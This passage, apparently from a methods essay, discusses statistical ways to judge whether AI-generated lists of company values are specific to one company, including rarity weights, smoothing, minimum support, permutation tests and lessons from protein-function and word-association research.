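| Frequency-only baseline | 0.401 | 0.198 | 0.619 | 0.320 |

(The paper's text gives GO-LTR's weighted score for molecular function as 0.593.)

Weighting lowered every method's F-score, even the best method's, so a validator shouldn't conclude that a list of values is generic just because its weighted score is lower than its unweighted one. The size of the drop is more informative. For molecular function, GO-LTR lost about 13% of its score, while the baseline lost half.

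The baseline beat BLAST at predicting locations in the cell when terms were unweighted, but lost when they were weighted. Armah-Sekum and colleagues compared six methods across three categories of terms, and weighting changed the order in only one other place. For molecular function, the neural network DeepGOCNN beat a second version of BLAST without weights (0.501 to 0.443) and lost with them (0.344 to 0.383). Weighting also made little difference when Amburn and colleagues compared AltereGO with eight other methods. AltereGO was significantly better than six of them on both the unweighted F-score and the weighted error in bits, and did not differ significantly from the other two on either measure.

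By analogy, weighting probably leaves most lists in the same order. A reversal seems more likely when one list is close to generic, but DeepGOCNN's case shows that two methods can also switch ranks when both use information about the protein.

The choice of weighted measure also matters. For locations in the cell, the baseline had a lower weighted F-score than BLAST but still did better on semantic distance, protein researchers' term for the combined error in bits (10.9 against 12.3, where lower is better). Semantic distance counts the bits of wrong answers without dividing by anything, so it heavily penalizes a method that makes many specific mistakes. In the company example, List B does better on both measures, with a semantic distance of 8.28 against List A's 10.35.

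### Rare does not mean important

A serious objection to rarity weighting is that a company may hold a common value sincerely, and that value may matter more than any other, particularly for compliance. For example, integrity has a rarity weight of zero among the 2020 study's health care services companies because all of those with official values listed it. Yet an AI assistant that helps someone falsify a hospital's billing records does something far worse than one that recommends an expensive hotel.

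Omitting integrity also barely lowers rarity-weighted recall, which is still 0.95 in the example when integrity is the only value missing. Someone who read that number as a measure of quality could approve instructions that never mention honesty.

The objection is correct about importance, but a rarity weight measures only how uncommon a value is among companies. Frugality has nine times the weight of integrity because far fewer companies have it. The ratio would be the same if this company's employees regarded frugality as a minor habit and a lapse in integrity as grounds for dismissal.

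The comparison with biographies also fails here. Readers lose nothing when CORE removes the claim that a footballer breathes, but it isn't obvious in advance that employees will say their company has integrity, and a lack of integrity can badly hurt a company.

Importance has to be measured separately. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this for factual answers, called VITAL. A language model labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important to the user's question, whether or not the claim is true. The simplest VITAL scores are precision and recall for the vital information alone.

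One example in the VITAL paper asks how many planets are in the solar system. A measure of surprise would presumably give the correct answer, eight, little weight because it is very common knowledge, but VITAL counts it as vital because it answers the question. A response that gives nine can still have high ordinary precision if it adds plenty of correct details about the planets.

To test the scores, the researchers collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a model make two altered copies of each answer, one that omitted the most important information and one that got it wrong. For questions with a single answer, the error lowered ordinary precision from 82.6% to 76.6% and VITAL precision from 72.8% to 48.7%. Omitting the information lowered ordinary recall from 27.7% to 19.1% and VITAL recall from 52.4% to 27.5%.

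VITAL was less helpful for open-ended questions, where the error lowered ordinary precision by 4.8 points and VITAL precision by 7.3. Wanner and colleagues explain that it is often unclear which information matters most in such answers. In a biography, for instance, a person's occupation may or may not matter more than their birthplace.

A request for a company's values is open-ended in the same way, so a general instruction to label the important ones would probably not work well. Labelling the values that are vital for a particular use should be easier. Suppose compliance staff, before seeing either list, decide that integrity and respect are vital for an assistant that drafts letters to customers. List A includes both and List B only integrity, so recall for the vital values is 1.00 for List A and 0.50 for List B. For an assistant that approves purchases, they might choose integrity and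 frugality, and the two scores would be reversed.

If each value's importance were multiplied by its rarity to give a single score, a value that every company holds would get zero however important it was. Readers also couldn't tell whether a low total came from missing something important or something unusual. There is also no agreed source for the weights. Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set importance weights, which they think would have to reflect users' preferences and might depend on the type of question or topic.

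The better reply to the objection is to report both the weighted and unweighted scores, because they measure different things. Unweighted recall shows how many of the values employees report are on the list, which matters to an employer who wants to use it. Weighted recall helps show whether the list contains information specific to the company, which matters to someone deciding whether a model or vendor can produce tailored lists at all.

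The protein function prediction contests use both weighted and unweighted measures. In *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods*, Jiang, Oron and colleagues (2016) evaluated 126 methods, mainly using unweighted precision and recall and weighted errors in bits. They warned that any single number taken from these measures may not suit a method's purpose. The third contest also used both kinds of measure, according to Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*. In the official software by Piovesan and colleagues, the weights are an optional addition to the unweighted scores.

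Having both scores matters even more for company values than for proteins. Zhou and colleagues justify the lower weight for a term like "protein binding" by saying that predicting such a general function is less useful. A biologist learns little from that prediction, so rarity and usefulness largely coincide for proteins. But in an AI assistant's instructions, a common instruction can be more useful than a rare one.

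Reporting both scores doesn't help if someone then picks lists by the weighted score alone. They would choose List B, and the assistant that drafts letters would have no instruction about respect. A safer rule is to compare weighted scores only among lists that include every vital value. List B fails this test until somebody adds respect. Its unweighted recall is then 0.60, the same as List A's, and its weighted recall is also 0.60, compared with 0.23 for List A. The edited list is a better set of instructions, but only the original scores are evidence of how well the model identified the values employees report.

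## When a rare match is noise, and how to limit its effect

List B beat List A on weighted recall, 0.48 to 0.23, because it contained frugality. Suppose the validator finds that, of the 30 survey respondents, 18 named integrity, 18 candour, 15 collaboration and 9 respect, but only one named frugality. If the validator decides that one mention isn't enough and drops frugality from the reported values, the total weight to recover falls from 13.02 bits to 7.37. List A's weighted recall then rises to 0.41 and List B's falls to 0.08.

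So one remark determined which list had the higher rarity-weighted score. Unweighted recall also changes, rising from 0.60 to 0.75 for List A and falling from 0.40 to 0.25 for List B, but List A leads either way. Rarity weights make a comparison more sensitive to the values that usually have the least evidence.

### How false matches on rare values arise

The simplest explanation is that the one employee who named frugality was untypical, perhaps because her manager refuses to pay for taxis. In the data, this appears as a value with a single supporter, and such values are more common than their weights suggest. Suppose 2% of employees everywhere would name frugality, whatever their company is like. The chance that at least one of 30 respondents names it is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%. If one mention were enough at every company, frugality would have a prevalence of about 45% and a weight of 1.14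 bits. It got 5.64 bits because the prevalence table used a stricter standard than the survey did.

A rare label can also be another word for a common value. Suppose an employee and the model both write "uprightness", and the label scheme keeps it separate from integrity. If 3 of 500 organisations use that word, the match gets a weight of 7.38 bits instead of the 0.62 it would get under integrity. The sign of this problem is a rare label that means nearly the same as a common one. Organisations with the rare label will often lack the common one, because they have already expressed the idea in other words. Merging the two labels removes almost all of the match's weight.

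Some matches come from the company's website. Suppose the careers page includes the phrase "spend it like it's yours", the model repeats it, and an employee quotes it in a review, possibly with sarcasm. A coder, the person or program that assigns the labels, then labels all three as frugality. The sign of such a match is the same unusual wording in the official values, the generated list and the employee's comment. The match isn't accidental, and it shows that the model has some information about the company, though perhaps only the slogan. Statistical corrections won't catch it if many employees repeat a phrase they see every day. Somebody has to read the comments or ask employees for an example of the value in practice.

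Coding errors produce false matches as well. An employee who complains that "they watch every penny of the training budget" may be describing neglect, but a hurried coder could label the comment as frugality. Suppose a coder detects 80% of the values that are really there and wrongly detects a value in 2% of the organisations that lack it. For every 1,000 organisations, the results would be:

| True prevalence | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are correct |
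|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 19.9 | 17% |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 50% | 400 | 10 | 98% |

The coder is equally careful in all three rows. The rare value has fewer correct detections because few organisations have it, while the coder could wrongly detect it in nearly all of them. A false-detection rate of 2% is rather high for a careful coder, since with the 85 labels of Bourne and colleagues it would add more than one false value per organisation. At 0.2%, about 67% of detections of the rarest value would be correct. The sign of this problem is that a second, independent coder disagrees with the first mostly about the rare labels.

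If the same coder also labels the reference population, the same kinds of errors would make rare values look more common there. A value with a true prevalence of 0.5% would appear to have one of 2.4%, which lowers its weight from 7.64 to 5.39 bits. This lower weight partly offsets the coder's errors. The risk is greater when the prevalence table comes from a careful published study and the tested company's labels come from a quick pass by a program.

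Finally, the match may be real but its weight wrong, because the validator estimated the prevalence from too few organisations. The standard error of a surprisal is approximately

(1 / ln 2) × √((1 − p) / (N × p))

where N is the number of organisations in the reference population. This gives:

| Prevalence | Surprisal | Standard error, 100 organisations | Standard error, 500 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
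| 65% | 0.62 bits | 0.11 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 5% | 4.32 bits | 0.63 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 2% | 5.64 bits | 1.01 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 1.44 bits | 0.64 bits |

For rare values, the standard error is about 1.44 bits divided by the square root of the number of organisations that have the value, so a very small count is a sign that a match may be noise. The approximation is crude for counts of one or two, but it shows how slowly the error shrinks as the count grows. A validator would need about 3,300 organisations to reduce the standard error to 0.25 bits at 1% prevalence.

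With 500 organisations, a value at 1% should appear at five of them. There is about a one in eight chance that it appears at two or fewer, which gives a weight of at least 7.97 bits. There is a similar chance that it appears at eight or more, which gives a weight of at most 5.97 bits. A validator who picks the most distinctive values from the table will tend to pick ones whose prevalence was underestimated.

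### The same bias in research on words

Researchers who study which words occur together have long known about this problem. They often measure association with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log2(P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)))

PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. If the model lists a value for exactly those companies whose employees report it, then the probability that the model lists it, the probability that employees report it, and the probability of both all equal the value's prevalence, p, and the PMI is −log2 p. Surprisal is therefore the PMI of a perfect match, and it has the same bias towards rare events.

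In *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings*, Jungmaier, Kassner and Roth (2020) illustrate the bias with the name "San Francisco". Its two words nearly always occur together, so their PMI rises as they become rarer in a text, and is very high if the name appears only once. They add that a co-occurrence with a very rare word is more likely to be accidental than one with a common word.

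According to *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013), PMI uses only probabilities and ignores the absolute amount of evidence behind them. Surprisal has the same limitation. A value found at 1 of 50 organisations and a value found at 100 of 5,000 both get 5.64 bits, although the second estimate is far more reliable. The problem also arises in music. *Beneath (or beyond) the surface* (2020), which uses PMI to find recurring chord sequences, notes that even a single co-occurrence can produce a fairly high score. It describes coverage, the share of works in the collection that contain the sequence, as one way to offset this.

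Analysts of shopping data use the ratio inside the logarithm, which they call lift. *New probabilistic interest measures for association rules* (2008) compares lift in real grocery purchases with lift in simulated ones. Extreme values arose when two very rare items happened to occur together once. The usual remedy is to set a minimum support, which excludes combinations that occur in too few baskets. With a minimum of 0.1% of baskets, the real data contained higher lifts than the simulated data, but 50 pairs in the simulated data still had a lift above 2. The pairs with the highest lift always had support close to the minimum, so even a small change in the minimum changed which pairs ranked highest.

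A stricter minimum can greatly reduce the number of high-lift rules. *Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment* (2019) mines data from a large computing service for the causes of faults. It found 1,200 rules with a lift above 7 when each had to cover at least 10% of the records, but only six when the minimum was 40%. The extra rules weren't necessarily all false leads. Later filters removed 98% of the rules found at the 10% minimum, and many of those removed described the same underlying pattern.

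### Corrections and their costs

For company values, minimum support means counting a value as reported only if enough employees name it. The table below gives the chance that each of two values passes in a survey of 30 people. One is frugality at a company where it has no special importance and 2% of employees would name it. The other is a minority value that 10% would name.

| Minimum | Value that 2% would name | Value that 10% would name |
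|---|---|---|
| One employee | 45% | 96% |
| Two employees | 12% | 82% |
| Three employees | 2% | 59% |

Requiring at least two employees to report a value removes most of the noise but loses nearly one in five of the real minority values. Requiring three loses two in five. A larger survey is better if the validator can afford it. With 300 respondents and a minimum of 5%, each kind of error would occur less than 1% of the time. The minimum has to be the same share of employees at the tested company and in the reference population, and the surveys should preferably be of similar size.

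Smoothing changes the prevalence estimate instead. The previous recommendation was to add one to both counts. More generally, the validator can add any constant λ:

weight = log2((N + λ) / (n + λ))

where n is the number of organisations with the value. In a population of 500, a value at one organisation has a weight of 8.97 bits with no smoothing, 7.97 with λ at 1 and 6.40 with λ at 5. A value at 25 organisations goes from 4.32 to 4.27 and 4.07. The cost is that real rare values lose weight along with the doubtful ones.

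Jungmaier and colleagues tested how much smoothing helps when measuring word similarity. They added a constant to every count of how often two words occur together and compared the resulting similarities with people's judgements. A well-chosen constant improved the average score by about 10% to 16%, depending on the amount of text. One that was too high lowered the score by about 27% in a sample of two million words, while one that was too low seldom did noticeable harm, so they recommend a smaller constant when in doubt. Their constants don't transfer to company values, but the greater harm from too much smoothing is a reason to prefer λ at 1 to λ at 5.

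They also describe a discount from earlier work that depends on how often two words occur together and on how frequent the rarer one is. A simple version for company values uses the number of employees, m, who name the value:

weight = surprisal × m / (m + 1)

A single supporter halves the weight, while 18 supporters leave 95% of it. This avoids a sudden cut-off between one employee and two. But the formula is a rule of thumb and ignores the size of the survey, so one supporter among 10 respondents counts the same as one among 1,000.

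A cap is simpler still. The validator chooses a maximum weight c and uses

weight = min(surprisal, c)

A cap of 4.32 bits limits the weight of any value to that of a value found at 5% of organisations. This prevents a value found at one of 5,000 organisations from counting for 12.3 bits, but it also gives all values rarer than 5% the same weight.

These corrections have very different effects on the example. The table is based on an assumed reference population of 100 organisations. It also includes an earlier section's method of multiplying each weight by the share of employees who name the value.

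| Correction | Frugality's weight | List A's recall | List B's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.64 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adding one to both counts | 5.07 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Cap at 4.32 bits | 4.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Discount for few supporters | 2.82 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Multiplying by employee share | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| At least two employees | dropped | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Smoothing and the cap barely help here because the doubt is about whether frugality belongs among the reported values at all. To put List A ahead, a cap would have to be below 2.43 bits, the combined weight of collaboration and respect, and candour would then count for little more than innovation. The corrections that use the number of supporters have much more effect. For a well-supported value with a doubtful prevalence, smoothing and the cap would have much more effect than those corrections.

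### An error floor for the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a match, h/p, needs its own correction because it becomes very large when p is very small. Suppose an informed author names a reported value with probability h = 0.8 and a generic author names it with probability p = 0.002. The informed author is then 400 times as likely to produce a match, so the match adds 8.6 bits of evidence.

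That calculation assumes that an apparent match is always a real one. Suppose instead that a coding error or a stray remark creates a match 2% of the time when there should be none. Call this accidental rate ε. Both authors can benefit from such accidents, so the weight becomes

log2((h + (1 − h) × ε) / (p + (1 − p) × ε))

With ε at 0.02, the match is worth 5.2 bits, or odds of about 37 to 1. Most of the generic author's apparent matches on such a rare value would be accidents, so a match on an even rarer value would be only slightly stronger evidence. The weight can't exceed 5.3 bits, however small p becomes. The weight of integrity falls only from 0.30 to 0.29 bits.

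The penalty for an omission stays the same, because accidents reduce both authors' chances of an omission by the same proportion. For List B, the floor lowers frugality's weight from 5.32 to 4.34 bits, which shifts the odds from about 1.4 to 1 in favour of an informed author to about 1.5 to 1 in favour of a generic one. Neither figure is strong evidence, but the reversal shows how little support the original verdict had.

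The drawback is that the validator has to estimate ε. Double coding can do this roughly if a more careful coder checks a sample of the first coder's matches and a sample of the pairs the first coder rejected. A single rate also won't suit every value. For example, a model that copies slogans will produce false matches more often at companies with memorable slogans.

### Comparing shares of employees

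A different approach avoids the question of whether a company "has" a value. It compares the share of employees who name the value at this company, s, with the average share who name it at other companies, q. In company-value terms, lift is the logarithm of that ratio, and multiplying it by s gives

weight = s × log2(s / q)

A value gets a large weight only if a substantial share of a company's employees name it and that share is unusually high compared with other companies. If one employee in 30 names frugality and 2% do elsewhere, the lift is 0.74 bits and the weight is 0.02. If 60% name candour and 5% do elsewhere, the lift is 3.58 bits and the weight is 2.15.

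Using these weights for recall changes the verdict on both lists. The shares elsewhere are invented:

| Value | Share here | Share elsewhere | Weight | Found on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 60% | 40% | 0.35 | Lists A and B |
| Collaboration | 50% | 45% | 0.08 | List A |
| Respect | 30% | 25% | 0.08 | List A |
| Candour | 60% | 5% | 2.15 | neither |
| Frugality | 1 in 30 | 2% | 0.02 | List B |

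List A's recall is 0.19 and List B's is 0.14. Both are low because both lists missed candour, which makes up 80% of the total weight. The low scores seem right because candour sets this company apart, and 18 employees named it, so the result doesn't depend on one person's remark.

The baseline, q, must be a share of employees, not the share of organisations in the prevalence table, because the two can differ greatly. Suppose at least some employees name integrity at 90% of organisations, but on average only 20% of employees do. At a company where 60% name it, the correct lift is log2(0.60 / 0.20), or 1.58 bits. Dividing by 90% instead gives −0.58 bits, which wrongly implies that employees there name integrity less often than average. For a rare value, the lift from the prevalence table is also too low. If 40% of employees name humour at 5% of companies and nobody does elsewhere, the average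 employee share is 2%. The correct lift at one of those companies is 4.32 bits, but using the prevalence table gives 3.

The validator therefore needs answers to the same survey question from other companies. It is probably best to calculate the share at each company and average those shares, because if all employees were pooled, a few large employers would largely determine the baseline. The weight is negative when employees name a value less often here than elsewhere. For example, if 30% of employees name respect here and 40% do elsewhere, the weight is −0.12 bits. A negative weight makes little sense in a recall score, so the simplest choice is to set it to zero.

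Multiplying by s reduces the weight of every minority value, however large the survey. Researchers on drug safety have a correction for small numbers alone. They compare how many reports link a drug to a side effect with how many they would expect by chance. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* uses this version:

log2((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

The added halves pull the result towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage, and they matter most when the counts are small. Suppose one of 30 employees names a value that 0.1% of employees name elsewhere. The expected number is 0.03, so the plain lift is 5.06 bits, but the shrunken lift is only 1.50. If 100 of 3,000 employees name it, the share is the same, but the shrunken lift is 4.84 bits. Multiplying the plain lift by s gives about 0.17 bits in both cases. Validators can use shrinkage to check whether a value is really unusual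 here, even if only a minority hold it, or multiply by s to check whether it is a prominent part of the culture.

*Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* describes shrunken measures as generally more conservative and robust for sparse data and rare events. The ibrutinib study also required an expected count above 3 and a lower confidence limit above zero for a signal. That rule would be too strict for a survey of 30 employees, because a value would need a share above 10% elsewhere to have an expected count above 3. Candour would fail the test even though 18 employees named it.

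There is also evidence from genetics that shrinkage makes results easier to reproduce. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* measures how much more active each gene is in one strain than in another, as the logarithm of a ratio. Its researchers split the samples into two balanced halves and estimated these log ratios separately in each. Shrinking the poorly supported estimates towards zero considerably increased agreement between the halves. Some of that gain is automatic, because moving two noisy numbers towards zero also moves them towards each other. The result shows that shrunken estimates are more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

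### Prelec's information score

Lift resembles a score that Prelec proposed in 2004 as part of the "Bayesian truth serum", a method for encouraging honest answers to questions whose correct answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The information score of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. The score is positive for answers that are "surprisingly common", in the words of *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, and negative for those surprisingly uncommon.

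Suppose 60% of employees name candour but on average they predict that only 20% of their colleagues will. Candour's information score is then log2 3, or 1.58 bits. The score needs no data from other companies, because the predictions come from the same people as the answers.

However, the score compares how often employees name a value with how often they predicted it would be named, rather than with how often it is named at other companies. If a company is famous for candour, its employees might predict correctly that 60% of their colleagues will name candour. The information score would be zero, while the lift against other companies would still be 3.58 bits. A validator could use the score to find values that employees share without realising it, but the score can't replace a comparison with other companies.

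*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One-third of the items were invented, and the score heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. A closed survey of values could also include a few foils, such as values that plainly don't apply to the company. The share of employees who choose them would roughly estimate how often a value gets support by accident, which would help set the minimum support or the error floor. This estimate would not cover coding errors, since a closed survey needs no coding.

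### Checking whether one value decides the result

Even with corrections, the validator should check how much the verdict depends on any one value. The easiest way is to remove each value in turn from the lists and the employees' reports, then recalculate. In the original example, removing integrity, collaboration, respect or candour leaves List B ahead on weighted recall by at least 0.25, but removing frugality puts List A ahead by 0.33.

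Reporting the largest contribution also helps. Soneson and Fontes, who represent each list of genes as a series of numbers, note that multiplying a gene's numbers in two lists shows how much it contributes to their similarity. For company values, the equivalent is a value's share of the total matched weight. Frugality contributes 90% of List B's matched weight, while the largest contribution to List A's, from respect, is 50%. A large share doesn't make a match wrong, but it shows readers which evidence to examine. Readers should be able to see the employee comments behind that match and the number of people who made them.

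Resampling shows how easily the survey could have turned out differently. The validator draws 30 responses at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, recalculates the scores, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The one employee who named frugality will be missing from about 36% of these samples, and List A will usually win in those. A value with three supporters would be missing from only 4%. Soneson and Fontes used a related method, recalculating gene rankings from many subsamples of their data, because gene lists often change a lot when the sample changes slightly.

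The validator should also resample the organisations in the reference population, keeping each organisation's values together. If 2 of 100 organisations have frugality as a value, about 13% of the samples will contain neither of them, so the weights need smoothing. The verdict would stay the same, though, because List B leads as long as fewer than about 18.5% of organisations have frugality. In this example, surveying more employees would help more than adding organisations to the table.

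Resampling measures only random variation. If a coder always mistakes complaints about budgets for frugality, every sample will contain that mistake. Resampling won't reveal a copied slogan either. Catching these problems requires a second coder and a reading of the original comments.

Finally, the validator should fix the weights, like the labels, before seeing any results. That includes the reference population, the minimum support, the smoothing constant, any cap or error floor and the main measure. Most of these have several defensible settings, and the table of corrections shows that some settings favour List A and others List B, so somebody who tries them all and reports only one can usually find support for the list they prefer. If a different setting seems better afterwards, the validator can report it next to the original.

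### Testing the score with known errors

Another way to judge a score is to apply it to lists whose quality is already known. In *Novel comparison of evaluation metrics for gene ontology classifiers*, Plyusnin, Holm and Törönen (2019) did this for 37 measures of protein function prediction. Their method, called an artificial dilution series, mixes increasing amounts of noise into correct answers.

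The researchers began with the correct terms for each gene and replaced some with closely related broader terms, as a real prediction program might. They then created errors by swapping terms between genes, but only where the new term was far from every correct term for the gene that received it. They raised the share of errors from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and made many versions at each step. They also gave each gene four wrong terms with low confidence scores, which a sensible threshold could remove. A good measure should rank the resulting sets by true quality, so they calculated the rank correlation between the measure's scores and the sets' true quality.

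They then scored three sets of predictions that contained no information about individual genes. One gave every gene the 800 most common terms, another gave every gene the 800 rarest, and the third gave each gene 800 randomly chosen terms. For each set, they found what share of correct answers a diluted set needed to get the same score. The highest of the three shares became the measure's false positive score. A score of 0.30, for example, means that a set with no information about individual genes scored as well as one with 30% of the true signal.

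The table gives the range of results over three data sets, which had between 698 and 1,634 genes:

| Measure | Uses rarity weights | Rank correlation (higher is better) | False positive score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Jaccard overlap, pooled | yes | 0.965–0.970 | 0.06–0.17 |
| Combined error in bits | yes | 0.983–0.986 | 0.12–0.25 |
| F-score | no | 0.981–0.983 | 0.23–0.37 |
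| Resnik similarity, averaged over all pairs | yes | 0.77–0.92 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve, pooled | no | 0.90–0.95 | 0.88–1.00 |

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In two of the three data sets, an uninformative set of predictions scored as high on this measure as perfect predictions did. The researchers attribute this to the measure treating common and rare terms equally, even though a random guess at a common term is more likely to be right.

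Weighted Jaccard overlap was the most consistent measure and their strongest recommendation. Even without weights, its false positive scores were only 0.07 to 0.27, lower than the F-score's in every data set. Adding weights reduced them further, so both the formula and the weights helped. In a later *Correction* (2022) to their table of results, weighted Jaccard overlap is the only measure recommended without qualification.

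Other weighted measures had weaknesses, and how a measure combines its weights can matter as much as whether it has them. The combined error in bits was the best at ordering the diluted sets, but its false positive scores were higher than those of weighted Jaccard overlap. This surprised the researchers, because the combined error's weights emphasise rare terms. Resnik similarity scores a pair of terms by how informative their closest shared category is. Averaged over all pairs, it gave the uninformative sets no credit but was poor at separating better predictions from worse ones. When Plyusnin and colleagues matched each term with its best counterpart, averaged the scores in each direction and used the lower average, the rank correlation rose to between 0.945 and 0.966.

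For both weighted Jaccard overlap and the combined error, pooling all genes mostly worked better than averaging per-gene scores. This is some evidence against averaging company by company, which seemed the better default earlier. A company with only three reported values has a very noisy score, and pooling gives it less influence. It makes sense to report both pooled and per-company results and look into any large difference.

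These results come from protein data, and the ranking of measures varied even among the three data sets. The researchers also stress that their results depend on how they created the correct and wrong answers. A validator with reported values for 100 companies could run a similar test in an afternoon. The validator would start with exact copies of the reported values and replace a growing share with values from other companies. For the uninformative sets, the validator would give every company the same common values, then the same rare ones, then a random selection.

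Plyusnin and colleagues changed the predictions but treated the correct answers as reliable. This leaves out an important source of error, because a value reported by only one respondent, such as frugality, may be an error in the correct answers. A second series could leave the generated lists unchanged and add to each company's reported values one value that a single employee named at another company. If those additions often change which of two lists scores higher, the minimum support is too low for the weights.

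## Checking distinctiveness without rarity weights

Rarity weights depend on a prevalence table, which is least reliable for the rare values that get the largest weights. A validator with data on several companies can skip the table and test whether each AI-generated list fits its own company better than it fits the others.

### Scoring lists against the wrong companies

In a mismatched comparison, the validator scores every generated list against the reported values of every company. The table below shows the number of matches for three invented banks and three invented game studios. Each generated list and each set of reported values has five items, so three matches give a precision, recall and F-score of 0.60. Bold marks each list's count for its own company.

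| List written for | Bank 1 staff | Bank 2 staff | Bank 3 staff | Studio 1 staff | Studio 2 staff | Studio 3 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | **4** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bank 2 | 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bank 3 | 3 | 3 | **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Studio 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **3** | 2 | 3 |
| Studio 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Studio 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **3** |

The lists average 3.0 matches at their own company and 1.8 at the others. A permutation test shows how often a gap like this would arise if the lists had nothing to do with the companies they were written for:

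1. Calculate the average own-company score, here 3.0.
2. Shuffle the companies, so that each list is paired with one company's employees at random. Leave the lists and the reported values themselves unchanged.
3. Calculate the average score for the new pairs.
4. Repeat this for every possible order. Six companies have 720 orders. With more companies, 10,000 random shuffles are enough.
5. Count the orders that score at least as high as the real one, including the real one itself, and divide by the total. This is the p-value.

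In the example, 12 of the 720 orders average at least 3.0, so the p-value is 0.017. The lists contain some information about the companies.

That information could be just the industry. To check, the validator shuffles banks only with banks and studios only with studios, which leaves 36 orders. The same 12 orders score at least 3.0, because any order that pairs a bank's list with a studio scores lower. The p-value is now 12/36, or 0.33. Lists average 2.75 matches at other companies in the same industry, almost as many as at their own. So there is good evidence that the model can tell a bank from a studio, but very little that it can tell one bank from another. (Six companies are too few to rule it out.)

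A small difference can have a low p-value. *Dyadic Person Similarity Predicts Similarity in Face Judgements* tested whether people who rate their own social traits alike also judge faces alike. The correlation was only 0.125, but it was higher than in all 1,000 random shuffles of the participants. A validator with hundreds of companies could easily get a similar result, so the gap between own-company and other-company scores should appear next to the p-value.

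Weighted scores also need the mismatched comparison. Weighting lowers the expected precision of the generic list of four common values only from 0.50 to 0.47, because it reduces the total weight of the list along with the weight of the matches. The mismatched comparison gives no advantage to a model that writes the same list for every company. The model's average score is the same however the lists are paired with companies, so the p-value is 1.

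The validator can also run the permutation test on weighted scores. The weights must not depend on which list goes with which company, but they don't have to be accurate. An inaccurate prevalence table makes the test less likely to detect real knowledge, but it doesn't make false positives more likely, since the shuffled scores use the same weights.

When only one company has survey data, the model can write lists for 100 other companies, and the validator can score all of them against the surveyed company's employees. If the company's own list beats at least 96 of the 100, the p-value is below 0.05. This test requires little beyond the original survey. It would also show that List A from the earlier examples isn't distinctive if the model writes much the same list for every company, because many of the other lists would get three matches too.

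Another useful baseline is a list that the model writes from the company's industry and size, without its name. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) made a similar comparison for "digital twins", language models that answer surveys in place of particular people. Twins with a person's full survey record had an accuracy of 0.748, and twins with only demographic information had 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629, so both were only about 0.12 above chance.

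None of these comparisons detects a copied slogan, because it really is specific to the company.

### Picking the right company

A simpler check uses the same table to count how often a list matches its own company better than any other company. With k candidate companies, a list that carries no information matches its own company best 1/k of the time.

In the example, only Bank 1's list fits its own company better than any other. Bank 3's list fits both other banks better than it fits Bank 3. For each of the remaining four lists, its own company ties for best fit with one or two others, so the list gets a half or a third of a point. The total is 2.83 points out of 6, or 47%. That is well above the 17% expected by chance, but only 14 points above the 33% that someone would get by knowing only the industry.

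An identification rate is hard to interpret without k, the number of candidates. A rate of 40% is twice chance with 5 candidates and 20 times chance with 50. The choice of candidates also matters, since a bank is easy to identify among 49 game studios.

Identification handles generic lists correctly. If a model writes the same list for every company, that list always matches the same company best, so identification is right exactly once in k attempts. But a company whose employees report many common values can be the best match for lists written for other companies. The validator should therefore also find which of the k lists best fits each company's reported values.

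Identification discards a lot of information that an average score keeps, because a list that narrowly comes second counts the same as one that comes last. It can also be more sensitive than an average to a single rare match, because common values leave many companies nearly tied and one chance match can then decide which comes first.

People can do the identifying instead. In the *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven acquaintances of one person ranked a mix of real and simulated answers by how plausibly each came from that person. Five strangers who had only a basic profile of the person took a similar test. Employees could see five companies' value lists, unnamed and in random order, and choose the one that describes their own company. Outsiders who know only the company's industry and size could do the same. If the outsiders choose correctly as often as the employees, the list probably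 contains little beyond what is typical of the industry. This test needs no label scheme, although employees may recognise their company's list from a slogan.

### Subtracting the average company

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied how well people understand each other. In a typical experiment, a judge predicts how other people will describe themselves, and the researcher counts the errors. A judge who knows nothing about a person can still do well by predicting what most people say.

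Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that the average squared error of such predictions is the sum of four parts. For company values, imagine that a model predicts the share of employees who will name each value at each company. The parts are then:

- **Elevation:** the model's predicted shares are too high or too low overall.
- **Differential elevation:** it misjudges which companies' employees name more values than others.
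- **Stereotype accuracy:** it misjudges how often employees name each value at the average company.
- **Differential accuracy:** it misjudges which companies are above or below average on a particular value, after allowing for the other three errors.

Stereotype accuracy is what a good generic list has. Differential accuracy is the part that shows knowledge of a particular company.

Cronbach illustrated the difference with eight job candidates who interviewed each other and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. Their predictions of the average answer to each question correlated at about 0.74 with the real averages. Their predictions of how people differed on the same question generally had low, though positive, correlations with the real differences. He treated the data only as an illustration, since eight people are far too few to generalise from.

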